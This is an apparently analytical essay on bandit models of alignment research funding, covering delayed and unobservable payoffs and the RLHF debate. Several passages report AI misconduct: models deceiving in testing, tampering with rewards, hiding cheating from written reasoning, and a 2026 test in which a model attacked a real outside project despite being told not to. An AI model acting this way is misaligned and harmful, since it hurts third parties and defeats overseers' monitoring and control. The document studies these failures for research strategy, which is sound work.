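# Delayed and Unobservable Payoffs in Bandit Models of Alignment Research

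## Bandit problems and research agendas as arms

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model in which someone chooses repeatedly among options without knowing their value. The chooser can find out how good an option is only by trying it, and each try uses up a turn that might have gone to a better one. The name comes from slot machines, which gamblers used to call one-armed bandits. The chooser is like a gambler facing a row of machines that look alike but pay out at different rates. The model began in medicine in 1933, when Thompson proposed a way to divide patients between two treatments in a clinical trial so that doctors could learn which worked better without giving too many people the worse one. Today companies use bandit methods to choose advertisements and set prices.

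Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, is divided into agendas, which are lines of work that can absorb money or people. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study what goes on inside neural networks, while researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. A funder or a laboratory's research lead must repeatedly divide money, staff and computing power among these agendas without knowing which of them will matter. The bandit model seems to fit this job, with agendas as the arms, but a bandit learner needs to see its payoffs well before its last choice. The value of an agenda may become clear only when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

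### The model

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic bandit problem as a game with K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward, a number between 0 and 1. Each arm's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average that the learner does not know. T is called the horizon, after which the choices no longer matter.

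The usual measure of performance is regret: the payoff lost, added up over all rounds, by not having pulled the best arm every time. Write μ* for the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) for the average reward of the arm that the learner pulls in round t. Then

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

If one arm pays 0.6 on average and the other 0.4, a learner who spends 30 of 100 pulls on the worse arm has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6. Regret can't be avoided altogether, since it takes some pulls of the worse arm to discover that it is worse, so its growth rate is more informative. In *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of pulls, T, which shows that it is learning. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner never closes in on the best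 arm.

Exploitation means pulling the arm with the highest average reward so far, and exploration means pulling another arm to learn about it. A learner who only exploits (a "greedy" learner) can get stuck on an inferior arm. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated three arms that succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, and the greedy learner did not always settle on the best one. Suppose it starts with the 70 percent arm and gets two successes. Its estimate for that arm is then above the 50 percent it assumes for the two untried arms, so it keeps pulling the same arm and learns only that this arm is decent.

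Exploring on a fixed schedule is also wasteful. Slivkins compares a learner who tries every arm a set number of times and then commits for good with one who adjusts as the rewards come in. Over T rounds, the first learner's regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly T^(2/3), and the second's no faster than roughly √T. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, those bounds are about 460 and 100. The second bound is lower because that learner can use each reward in making the next choice.

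### Two rules for choosing

The optimism rule, or UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each arm a score, and the learner pulls the arm with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has already pulled that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which halves when the number of pulls quadruples. Its size comes from a standard result that the arm's true average almost certainly lies within the bonus of the observed one, so the score is about the highest value the arm could plausibly have. An arm can score well because its observed average is high or because the learner has rarely pulled it, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to pull it. Mistakes also correct themselves, because each pull of a poor arm shrinks the bonus that raised its score.

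Thompson sampling uses chance where the optimism rule has a bonus. For every arm the learner keeps a spread of beliefs about its success rate. When rewards are plain successes and failures, a convenient form for these beliefs is the beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1, which makes every rate equally likely. In each round the learner follows one instruction:

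draw a rate θ from beta(α, β) for each arm, and pull the arm with the largest θ

A success then adds 1 to that arm's α, and a failure adds 1 to its β. Russo and colleagues illustrate the effect with three arms that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, 400 of 1,000, and two of five. A greedy learner would keep choosing the first arm more or less forever. Under Thompson sampling, the first arm has an 82 percent chance of being chosen next and the third has an 18 percent chance, while the second has almost no chance. These percentages are also the probabilities, given the evidence so far, that each arm is the best of the three.

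### Two arms and five pulls

This example has two arms, A and B, and a horizon of ten rounds. The learner first tries each arm once; A succeeds and B fails. After that, the learner chooses by the optimism rule, as the table shows. The last column gives the probability that Thompson sampling would choose B next, given the same record.

| Round | Arm pulled | Result | Score of A afterwards | Score of B afterwards | Chance of B next (Thompson) |
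| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | A, then B | success, then failure | 3.15 | 2.15 | 17% |
| 3 | A | failure | 2.02 | 2.15 | 30% |
| 4 | B | failure | 2.02 | 1.52 | 20% |
| 5 | A | success | 1.91 | 1.52 | 11% |

(The scores exceed 1, the largest possible reward, because after so few pulls the learner can rule out almost nothing.)

A has the higher score after two rounds, so it gets round 3, and fails. Its average drops to 0.5 and its bonus drops from 2.15 to 1.52. B now scores higher, even though its average is still zero, because the learner has tried it only once. So B gets round 4, fails again and falls behind. If B had succeeded, the two arms would have had identical records, so their scores would have tied at 2.02 and Thompson sampling would have chosen between them at even odds. A greedy learner would never have gone back to B, because A's average cannot return to zero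 after one success and B's stays at zero until the learner pulls it again.

If the "Result" column is blank, the optimism rule has no average to add its bonus to. Under Thompson sampling, the learner's beliefs never change from where they started, so it in effect chooses at random every round until the horizon.

### Agendas as arms

Treating research projects as arms is a fairly old idea. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, traces the theory to 1979 and the work of Gittins and Weitzman; Gittins had earlier written a doctoral thesis on allocating resources in chemical research. There is also decent evidence that some laboratories behave this way. From 2000 to 2015, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a $1.3 billion program whose labs worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, treated each protein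 as an arm and each experimental trial as a pull, which gave nearly a million pulls on more than 300,000 arms. Of these trials, 98 percent failed.

A variant of UCB1 with an exploration bonus that fades over time matched the labs' choice of trials better than the other decision rules Zhuo tested. On later decisions that Zhuo had not used to fit it, the model gave a probability of 73 to 87 percent to the trials the labs ran, and under 1 percent to those they did not. Greedy rules did worse in simulations of every lab. In the earlier version of the study, Zhuo estimated that without exploration the labs would have published 51 percent fewer structures and collected 57 percent fewer citations. These results come from simulations in a fitted model and depend on its assumptions, though lab managers told Zhuo that the bandit picture broadly matched how they worked. The labs' own rule was not always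 the best one available, since one major lab could have gained up to 28 percent by exploring first and then committing.

Bandit models are appealing for alignment because there are many candidate agendas, most will probably fail, and the number of rounds is limited. The model gives an allocator a reason to fund an unfamiliar agenda even when its estimated value is lower than the current favorite's, and some idea of when to stop. People in the field already talk in these terms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, describes how long to persist with a hard research direction as an explore-exploit question.

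| Bandit model | Protein labs | Alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm | a protein | an agenda |
| Pull | an experimental trial | a grant or a researcher-year |
| Round | a day's allocation of trials | a funding or planning cycle |
| Horizon | the life of the NIH program | the rounds left before transformative AI |
| Reward | a published structure, weighted by what NIH valued | the agenda's true payoff |
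| When the allocator sees it | when the trial's outcome is known | after transformative AI arrives, or perhaps never |

The true payoff in the right-hand column is how much an agenda contributes to transformative AI turning out well, compared with a world in which nobody pursued it.

Parts of this mapping are rough. The basic model has separate arms with fixed average rewards, but an agenda's tenth researcher-year builds on the nine before it, researchers on one agenda borrow from others, and advances in AI can change what an agenda is worth. Bandit theorists can handle much of this. Slivkins covers versions in which rewards change over time or depend on circumstances, and Zhuo used the outcome of a trial on one protein to update the lab's beliefs about similar proteins. The mismatch in the last row of the table is harder to fix, because all these versions still rely on rewards that the learner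 has seen.

The protein labs are also a small warning about how to define a reward. Before 2009 NIH strongly favored the number of structures and their novelty. By mid-2008 critics were objecting that the program gave too little weight to biomedically important proteins, and NIH changed its preferences. Zhuo's estimates indicate that the labs' choices responded. So the labs had been pursuing what the agency counted, and people could notice the gap between that and what medicine needed because they could examine the published structures and judge their medical value. An alignment allocator has no such list to inspect. It has only proxies, which are available early and can stand in for the true payoff, such as publications, benchmark scores and reviewers' ratings.

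### The argument

The worry about proxies can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Bandit learning needs observed rewards.
2. Allocators do not observe the true payoff of alignment work while they are still making allocation decisions.
3. Allocators therefore learn from proxies.
4. Proxies track some agendas better than others.

**Conclusion:** exploration shifts toward measurable agendas, those whose progress shows quickly and clearly in the proxies, for reasons unrelated to their worth.

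Bandit problems require observed rewards almost by definition. Slivkins distinguishes settings in which the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, that reward plus some further information, or the rewards of all arms, so the learner always sees the pulled arm's reward. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) specifies that the learner observes this reward "immediately after playing the arm". Bartók and colleagues study a wider class of problems, called partial monitoring, in which the learner receives a signal instead of observing the loss directly. Bandits are the special case where the signal is the loss. A learner can sometimes do well on signals alone if they carry enough information about the loss. The learner therefore needs to observe either the rewards or something sufficiently informative about them.

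The claim that the true payoff of alignment work is hidden during the years that matter is a factual one, and it could be partly false. Some of that work improves systems already in use, and those benefits are visible now. It is less clear how much an allocator can infer from them about transformative AI.

The argument assumes that allocators turn to proxies, though nothing forces them to. A funder could fix each agenda's share in advance and refuse to update on the results. Most people would find that hard to defend to a board, which is one reason to think the assumption holds in practice.

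Proxies such as publications and benchmark scores systematically bias allocation only if they detect progress better in some agendas than in others. If they were equally noisy for every agenda, allocators would learn slowly and make more mistakes, but those mistakes would not systematically favor interpretability over scalable oversight or the reverse.

The phrase "unrelated to their worth" is probably the most contestable part, because quick, clear feedback helps researchers as well as funders. A group that can tell within two weeks that an idea has failed may get further in a year than one that cannot tell at all. If so, measurability is some evidence of an agenda's worth, and part of the shift toward measurable agendas is justified.

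## Why the payoff of alignment work may stay hidden

If allocators could see the true payoff of alignment work while they still had money to move, they would have little use for proxies. People who doubt that they can see it often say that alignment lacks feedback, but that phrase covers at least four separate obstacles:

- The payoff may come late. A 2027 grant might show its worth only in 2035, which is still useful to an allocator who has decisions to make in 2036.
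- The decisive test may happen only once. Alignment methods eventually have to work on an AI system that could take control away from people, and if they fail then, nobody may get to try again.
- All agendas share one outcome. If transformative AI goes well, that fact alone doesn't reveal which agendas helped.
- People may disagree about the sign of a contribution. They can agree on everything that followed from a piece of research and still dispute whether it made the world safer or more dangerous.

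The shared outcome is easy to underrate, because it would remain a problem even if transformative AI arrived next year and went well. Suppose funders had backed just two agendas, interpretability and scalable oversight, and let V stand for how well things turned out. Then

true payoff of interpretability = V(both agendas) − V(scalable oversight alone)

People would observe only V(both agendas). A good outcome would be consistent with interpretability alone having made the AI safe, with scalable oversight alone having done so, with either being enough, or with the AI having been safe all along. With ten agendas, funders could back any of 1,024 combinations, but people would see the outcome of only one. Medical researchers get around this problem by giving a drug to some patients and not to others, but funders can't compare our world with one in which they backed different agendas.

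The problem of late evidence is easier to reduce, because it shrinks if evidence arrives sooner or transformative AI arrives later. Waiting longer does not help separate the agendas' contributions.

### The one-try argument

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if this loop works for alignment, humanity probably survives, because people will notice the problems and fix them. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on the worlds where the loop fails.

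This means allocators get the most feedback where the true payoff is smallest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the loop has an even chance of working, and that humanity's chance of survival is 95 percent if it works and 30 percent if it doesn't. Alignment work can then add at most 5 percentage points in the worlds with good feedback and up to 70 in the others. Over 90 percent of the possible gain is therefore in worlds where allocators can't observe the payoff.

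Two of Wentworth's reasons for expecting the loop to break were already familiar in 2022. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, or a system might behave well in testing in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust reasons to expect the loop to break. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. Selecting for good-looking numbers can produce this result even if nobody intends it.

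Another example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harms appeared only after decades of large-scale use, too late for any laboratory test to catch. In a third case, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power would not have led them to ask.

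Wentworth also applies the argument to choosing experts, which is close to what a funder does. People who know little about software, for example, have trouble telling good engineers from bad ones. A funder who can't judge an agenda can consult specialists, but then has to judge the specialists with no more feedback about them than about the agenda.

This problem affects theory as much as experiments, because every observation anyone can use comes from a world without superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Tests on current models take place in that world, and theorists who develop mathematical theories of agents formed their sense of which assumptions are reasonable there too. Researchers on every agenda are working on a substitute for the real problem. They also have to decide how to measure progress, and for the hardest part of the problem they so far rely mostly on the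 opinions of other researchers. Those opinions can be well informed, but nobody can check them against a superintelligent system.

The weakest part of Wentworth's argument is probably its division of the future into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails, as if people could not influence which one they got. Developers could replace one large test with many smaller ones by training each model to be only slightly more capable than the last, testing it under strong containment, and waiting until they understand it before going on. Competing companies may not be willing to go that slowly, though, and even a cautious developer would at some point give a system more power than any earlier one had. The division also leaves out the many worlds between perfect feedback and none, where an allocator learns something useful about some agendas.

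### What researchers can check early

Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, thinks people exaggerate the shortage of feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recommends building laboratory examples of failures that might one day be catastrophic. Researchers could train an AI whose overseer corrects it whenever it cheats, then make it more capable until it could disable the overseer. If the AI behaves well until that point and then cheats, the researchers have a small version of the feared failure and can measure which remedies prevent it.

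Christiano has also argued that most serious proposals depend on something that researchers can test in harmless systems. A plan that relies on understanding a model's internal workings looks doubtful if nobody can understand those of today's models. Failing an early test is strong evidence against an agenda, though passing one is little evidence that the agenda will succeed. Such tests are still valuable to an allocator, who could stop funding a hopeless agenda years before transformative AI.

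A commenter on Christiano's post gave an example of how a laboratory success might mislead. A researcher, Alice, finds that an AI agent has learned to tamper with the source of its reward. She adds a penalty for getting close to tampering, and the tampering stops. But a more capable agent could gather a lot of harmless-looking knowledge about its surroundings without getting close to tampering, and later combine it into a plan. The penalty would not apply to any of those steps. Alice's measurement was correct, but the agent she tested could not plan this way.

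In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it. The paper is about whether humans could trust alignment research done by AI, but a funder reading a grant report has much the same problem.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a clear metric improved | Much of the research on making AI more capable |
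| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and check proofs | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a language model |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Early arguments that AI could be dangerous; overall safety strategies; methods that nobody can test yet |

On this view, a large part of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. It has advantages over biology or physics because researchers can look inside the systems they study and run experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith cites an experiment relevant to Wentworth's software executive, in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Training hid the problem, as Wentworth would predict, but the researchers were able to detect this.

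Conceptual research is harder to judge. Carlsmith points to philosophy and futurism, where people argue for a long time without reaching agreement. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check the work when they need to judge it, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's work on relativity doesn't count, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also move out of the category. Researchers proposed debate between AI systems as a method of supervision in 2018, before they could try it properly, and evidence came later, when more capable models made experiments possible.

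This distinction answers only part of the worry about hidden payoffs, because Carlsmith is asking whether people can tell good research from bad. A careful experiment may establish a fact about a current model that turns out to have no bearing on transformative AI. People could see from the start that the experiment was good, even though its payoff was zero. To estimate payoff from quality, an allocator also needs a view about which facts will matter later, and forming that view is itself conceptual research.

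Carlsmith's partial reply is to aim for a nearer target, AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. If people can build that, they may not have to work out how to align a superintelligent system themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building it won't take major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Researchers could then use such systems to improve how they evaluate everything else. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties can reach them with the AI's help. An allocator could see progress towards this nearer target but still wouldn't know whether reaching it leads to a good outcome.

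Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that evaluation is difficult in other fields, including capabilities research, because this gives companies a commercial reason to get better at it. But capabilities research has a further check. If a company misjudges which results make a model more useful, customers eventually notice and revenue falls. For results meant to make a future model safe, the last check before the decisive test is somebody's judgment, and Wentworth's point about choosing experts applies to that person too.

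### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is among the most widely used products of alignment research, so it is a good test of how much time and experience can reveal about the payoff of such work. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the original model to give answers that score well. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Almost nobody disputes that it makes models more helpful and better behaved in ordinary use, but people still argue about whether developing it made the world safer.

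In 2023, Christiano judged that the early work had been worthwhile. His reasons were that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals such as debate use the same technical parts. He also thought that somebody else would have developed RLHF before long. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

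There are two main arguments on the other side. The first is that RLHF made AI products far more attractive, which drew in money that sped up the development of dangerous systems. The second, from Wentworth, is that RLHF is "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it rewards a model for whatever looks good to a human rater. Training removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook, so later failures come with less warning. Christiano replies that developers can still train models without RLHF for comparison, or train one with weak raters and have stronger raters check the results. That makes RLHF a convenient way to produce realistic examples of the problem Wentworth describes.

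A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano objected to the figure until he learned that the commenter was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. He thought an increase of 2 to 5 percent was reasonable, and guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The commenter thought this money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it went directly towards building human-level systems.

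They nearly agreed on the size of ChatGPT's effect, but not on how much of it was due to RLHF. Two models OpenAI had released looked like a natural comparison, since it trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good answers and the later text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. One commenter who had tested text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, much better at dialogue. Another pointed out that the two davinci models might also differ in their underlying training data, in which case comparing them would show little about the effect of RLHF.

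In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that was openly hostile to some users. The commenter took this behavior as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product, relying on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it. If that is right, RLHF sped up the industry considerably and also did more to make models behave well than Christiano's account suggested. The episode therefore suggests that RLHF had a larger effect, but doesn't indicate whether that effect was good or bad.

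A rough formula shows what is missing:

net effect on safety = safety gained from the research − (weeks of preparation lost × safety value of a week)

The estimate of one to four weeks covers the time lost to ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share would be smaller. No one in the exchange estimated the other two quantities. The safety value of a week depends on how much useful work researchers would do in it, and the safety gained depends on whether methods descended from RLHF still work in transformative AI.

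Another commenter argued that developing RLHF for the sake of alignment made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims, arguing that doing something earlier or in a different way can matter even if it was going to happen, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but it means that judging the work still requires estimating harms and benefits that nobody can observe. The objection that seemed most compelling to Christiano was that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had at the time. Researchers who had waited for better models might have lost very little.

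People still dispute whether RLHF research was beneficial overall, and delay can't explain why, since developers have used RLHF for years on a huge scale. The dispute persists partly because nobody can observe what would have happened if Christiano's team had worked on something else. It also persists because RLHF made AI both better behaved and more profitable, and people disagree about how to weigh those effects. More years of ordinary use won't resolve either problem.

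### What an incident in 2026 revealed

Current AI systems do sometimes fail in safety-relevant ways that people can examine closely. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations. In the most serious case it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards, so the conditions differed from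 those of a public release.

The model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

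An allocator can learn something about the value of alignment work from this. The training that taught Mythos 5 to answer direct questions correctly did not reliably govern its behavior in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training carried over poorly from one setting to the other, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. A research agenda that reported success based on such answers would have looked better than it was.

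The incident also gave evidence about particular lines of work. AISI discovered it because its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, which supports monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues write that access to the model's written reasoning was crucial to the investigation. This supports efforts to keep such reasoning readable. But they also describe a separate incident at Anthropic in which a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

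Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside party in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not say with confidence how much of the fall came from better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A bandit learner therefore could not infer the payoff of alignment work from this fall alone, even though the fall came within months.

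Even if the whole improvement is real, an outside funder would not know which agenda produced it, because the comparison was between finished models, and successive models differ in many ways at once. Anthropic could find out more by training versions of a model with and without a particular method. Researchers can repeat such experiments on present systems as often as they can afford, so they don't have to judge every agenda by a single shared outcome, but they can't repeat the arrival of transformative AI.

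The incident provides less evidence about the failures that Wentworth and others fear most. Järviniemi and colleagues think a push to finish the assigned task, rather than some other motive, probably biased Mythos 5's reasoning, though they add that this is difficult to analyze. They also limit their findings to cybersecurity exercises. An allocator can reasonably conclude that methods that fail on Mythos 5 are not good enough for more powerful systems given similar work. But the incident could not have shown whether methods that succeed on Mythos 5's successors would restrain a system that was deliberately hiding its aims, because AISI found the attack through an ordinary security alert and could then read the model's reasoning about it.

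## What happens to a bandit learner when rewards come late or never

The first premise of the argument was that bandit learning needs observed rewards. A reward may arrive only after the learner has made many more choices, or it may never affect anything the learner sees. Theorists have studied both cases and found that delay often does little harm if enough rounds remain, but that no number of rounds can make up for a reward the learner never sees any sign of.

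### Delay when rewards are random

In the basic bandit model each arm has a fixed average reward. Suppose every reward arrives d rounds after the pull that earned it. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that a learner can then keep its regret within this limit:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum, over all arms, of (gap × most rewards outstanding at once)

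An arm's gap is how much lower its average reward is than the best arm's. A reward is outstanding if the learner has pulled the arm but not yet seen the result, so with a delay of d rounds, an arm can have at most d outstanding rewards at a time. If two arms pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average and the delay is ten rounds, the extra regret is at most 0.2 × 10 = 2, however many rounds the learner plays.

Joulani and colleagues get this result by putting an ordinary bandit algorithm inside a wrapper that stores rewards in a separate queue for each arm. When the inner algorithm selects an arm, the wrapper gives it a stored reward from that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the wrapper keeps pulling the arm until a reward arrives. One random reward from an arm is as good as another, so the inner algorithm runs just as it would without delay. The only wasted pulls are those the wrapper makes while it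 waits.

How a learner chooses arms while it waits for rewards also matters. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the optimism rule can do badly here. An arm's average doesn't change until new rewards arrive, so with a delay of d rounds the learner may pull the leading arm d times in a row, then do the same with the next one. With K arms, the delay can reduce total reward by an amount on the order of K × d. Successive elimination, which pulls all surviving arms equally often and drops an arm once another is clearly better, lowers this loss to about d because it gathers evidence on every arm during the same wait. With eight agendas and a delay of ten rounds, the two losses are about 80 and 10, ignoring constants. A funder who has to wait for results may therefore do better to spread grants evenly than to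 keep backing the current favorite.

Lancewicki and colleagues show that if each reward arrives immediately with probability p and otherwise never arrives, regret grows by a factor of about 1/p. Losing half the rewards therefore roughly doubles the regret, but the learner still converges on the best arm.

These results assume that the delay is independent of the size of the reward, which is doubtful for research. Suppose 60 percent of projects on agenda A succeed, compared with 40 percent on agenda B. A's failures show within a year and its successes take five, while the reverse is true for B. After three years, a funder has seen only failures from A and only successes from B. Alignment research may well have some of this pattern, since a method can fail in a laboratory next month but can't succeed on transformative AI until such AI exists.

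When a reward's delay depends on its value, Lancewicki and colleagues widen each arm's margin of error to allow for any value the missing rewards might take. The learner then has to wait for nearly all of them. With a gap of 0.2 between the arms' mean rewards, the guarantee depends on how long 95 percent of rewards take to arrive, and it gives no useful bound if more than 5 percent never do. Waiting for half of the rewards would be enough if the delays were unrelated to their values.

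### Delay when rewards can change

An agenda's average payoff may also change over time. Theorists often handle this with an adversarial model, in which an opponent sets every arm's reward for every round in advance, and any guarantee must hold for whatever sequence the opponent chooses. Regret is the gap between the learner's total reward and the total from always choosing the single arm that did best over the whole period.

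Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret in this model instead of adding to it. Their wrapper no longer works, because a reward from round 3 may not help predict the reward in round 13. An alternative for a delay of d rounds is to run d + 1 separate learners in rotation. If the delay is three rounds, four learners take turns, and each receives the reward from its last turn before its next one. But each learns from only a quarter of the data.

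Joulani and colleagues could not show whether a better method was possible for bandits. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, found one and proved that it was close to the best possible. Ignoring logarithms, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee is of the order of

√((K + d) × T)

With eight arms, 100 rounds and a delay of ten rounds, the regret bound is about 42, compared with 28 for no delay and 94 for learners used in rotation. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) showed that observations made during the wait can sometimes lower regret if their relation to the final reward is stable.

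If d is as large as T, the formula's limit on regret is more than T. Such a limit guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no learner can lose more than T anyway. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) studies a learner that skips any round whose reward would take too long to arrive. Each skipped round adds one to the limit on its regret. Skipping helps when a few rewards are very slow, but if all of them are, the learner skips every round and the limit is again T.

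### Ten rounds without results

Suppose a funder makes grants every six months for five years, and the true payoffs become visible only when transformative AI arrives, just after the tenth round. The funder would make every choice without seeing a true payoff, just as it would with a fixed delay of ten rounds (d ≥ T in the notation above).

If no results arrive before the end, the funder's choices can't depend on which agenda is best, whether rewards are random or adversarial. With eight agendas and 10 rounds, at least one agenda gets no more than 10/8 = 1.25 rounds on average. If that agenda is the best by 0.2 a round, expected regret is at least 8.75 × 0.2 = 1.75, compared with 2 for a funder who never chose it. Doubling the number of rounds, T, doubles both figures, so regret grows in proportion to T.

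Seeing the payoffs even once before the end would help a learner a great deal. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) studied learners who make their pulls in M batches and see results only at the end of each batch. For random rewards, they proved that the best achievable regret over T pulls grows roughly like T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). The results of the last batch come too late to use, so a learner with M batches gets M − 1 useful looks at the payoffs.

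| Looks before the last choice | Regret grows like | For 10 rounds | For 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | T | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 4.6 | 464 |
| 2 | T^(4/7) | 3.7 | 193 |
| 3 | T^(8/15) | 3.4 | 136 |
| After every round | T^(1/2) | 3.2 | 100 |

(The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of arms, which can matter more than the exponent when there are only ten rounds.)

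Most of the gain comes from the first look. In Gao and colleagues' method, the learner pulls all arms equally until the first look, then drops those that are clearly worse and pulls the leader for the remaining rounds. A single look should come after about T^(2/3) rounds, which for this funder is a little over two years in. Choosing the times of the looks as results come in is hardly better than fixing them in advance.

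A later date for transformative AI helps the funder if payoffs become visible a fixed number of years after a grant, because it leaves more rounds in which to use the results. If payoffs become visible only when transformative AI arrives, the delay just adds more rounds without results.

### One outcome for eight agendas

The ten-round example made learning easier by assuming that each agenda's payoff would eventually be visible separately. In reality, all the agendas share one outcome. Suppose people learn only whether transformative AI went well. That yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to divide a list of possibilities into two groups. Identifying the best of eight agendas, each equally likely to be the best, takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which would require at least three such answers.

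Even under very favorable assumptions, a funder can learn little from a single good or bad outcome. Suppose that exactly one of the eight agendas matters and that AI goes well if and only if the funder backed it. If the funder backed four, the outcome narrows the list from eight to four, which raises the chance of naming the right one from one in eight to one in four. If the funder backed all eight, a good outcome was certain, so the funder learns nothing from it. The funder could identify the agenda that matters by observing three separate worlds, each with a different set of four agendas backed, but can observe only one.

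Finding out whether AI went well would give people at most one bit of information. If they were already 90 percent sure that it would go well, they would learn a little under half a bit on average.

Shared credit alone does not prevent a bandit learner from learning. Lancewicki and colleagues describe earlier work by Pike-Burke and colleagues on learners who see only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. If such a learner knows the average delay, it has much the same regret bound as a learner who sees every reward separately. Each round brings a new sum from a different mixture of pulls, so the learner can gradually work out what each arm contributes. Transformative AI would bring only one result from one mixture of pulls, so a learner could not separate the contributions this way.

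A detailed record of how transformative AI went would contain far more than one bit of information. Investigators might find that a monitoring method had caught a dangerous system, but they would still have to judge what would have happened without it. In the ten-round example, the funder would also have no grants left to make by then.

### Payoffs that leave no trace

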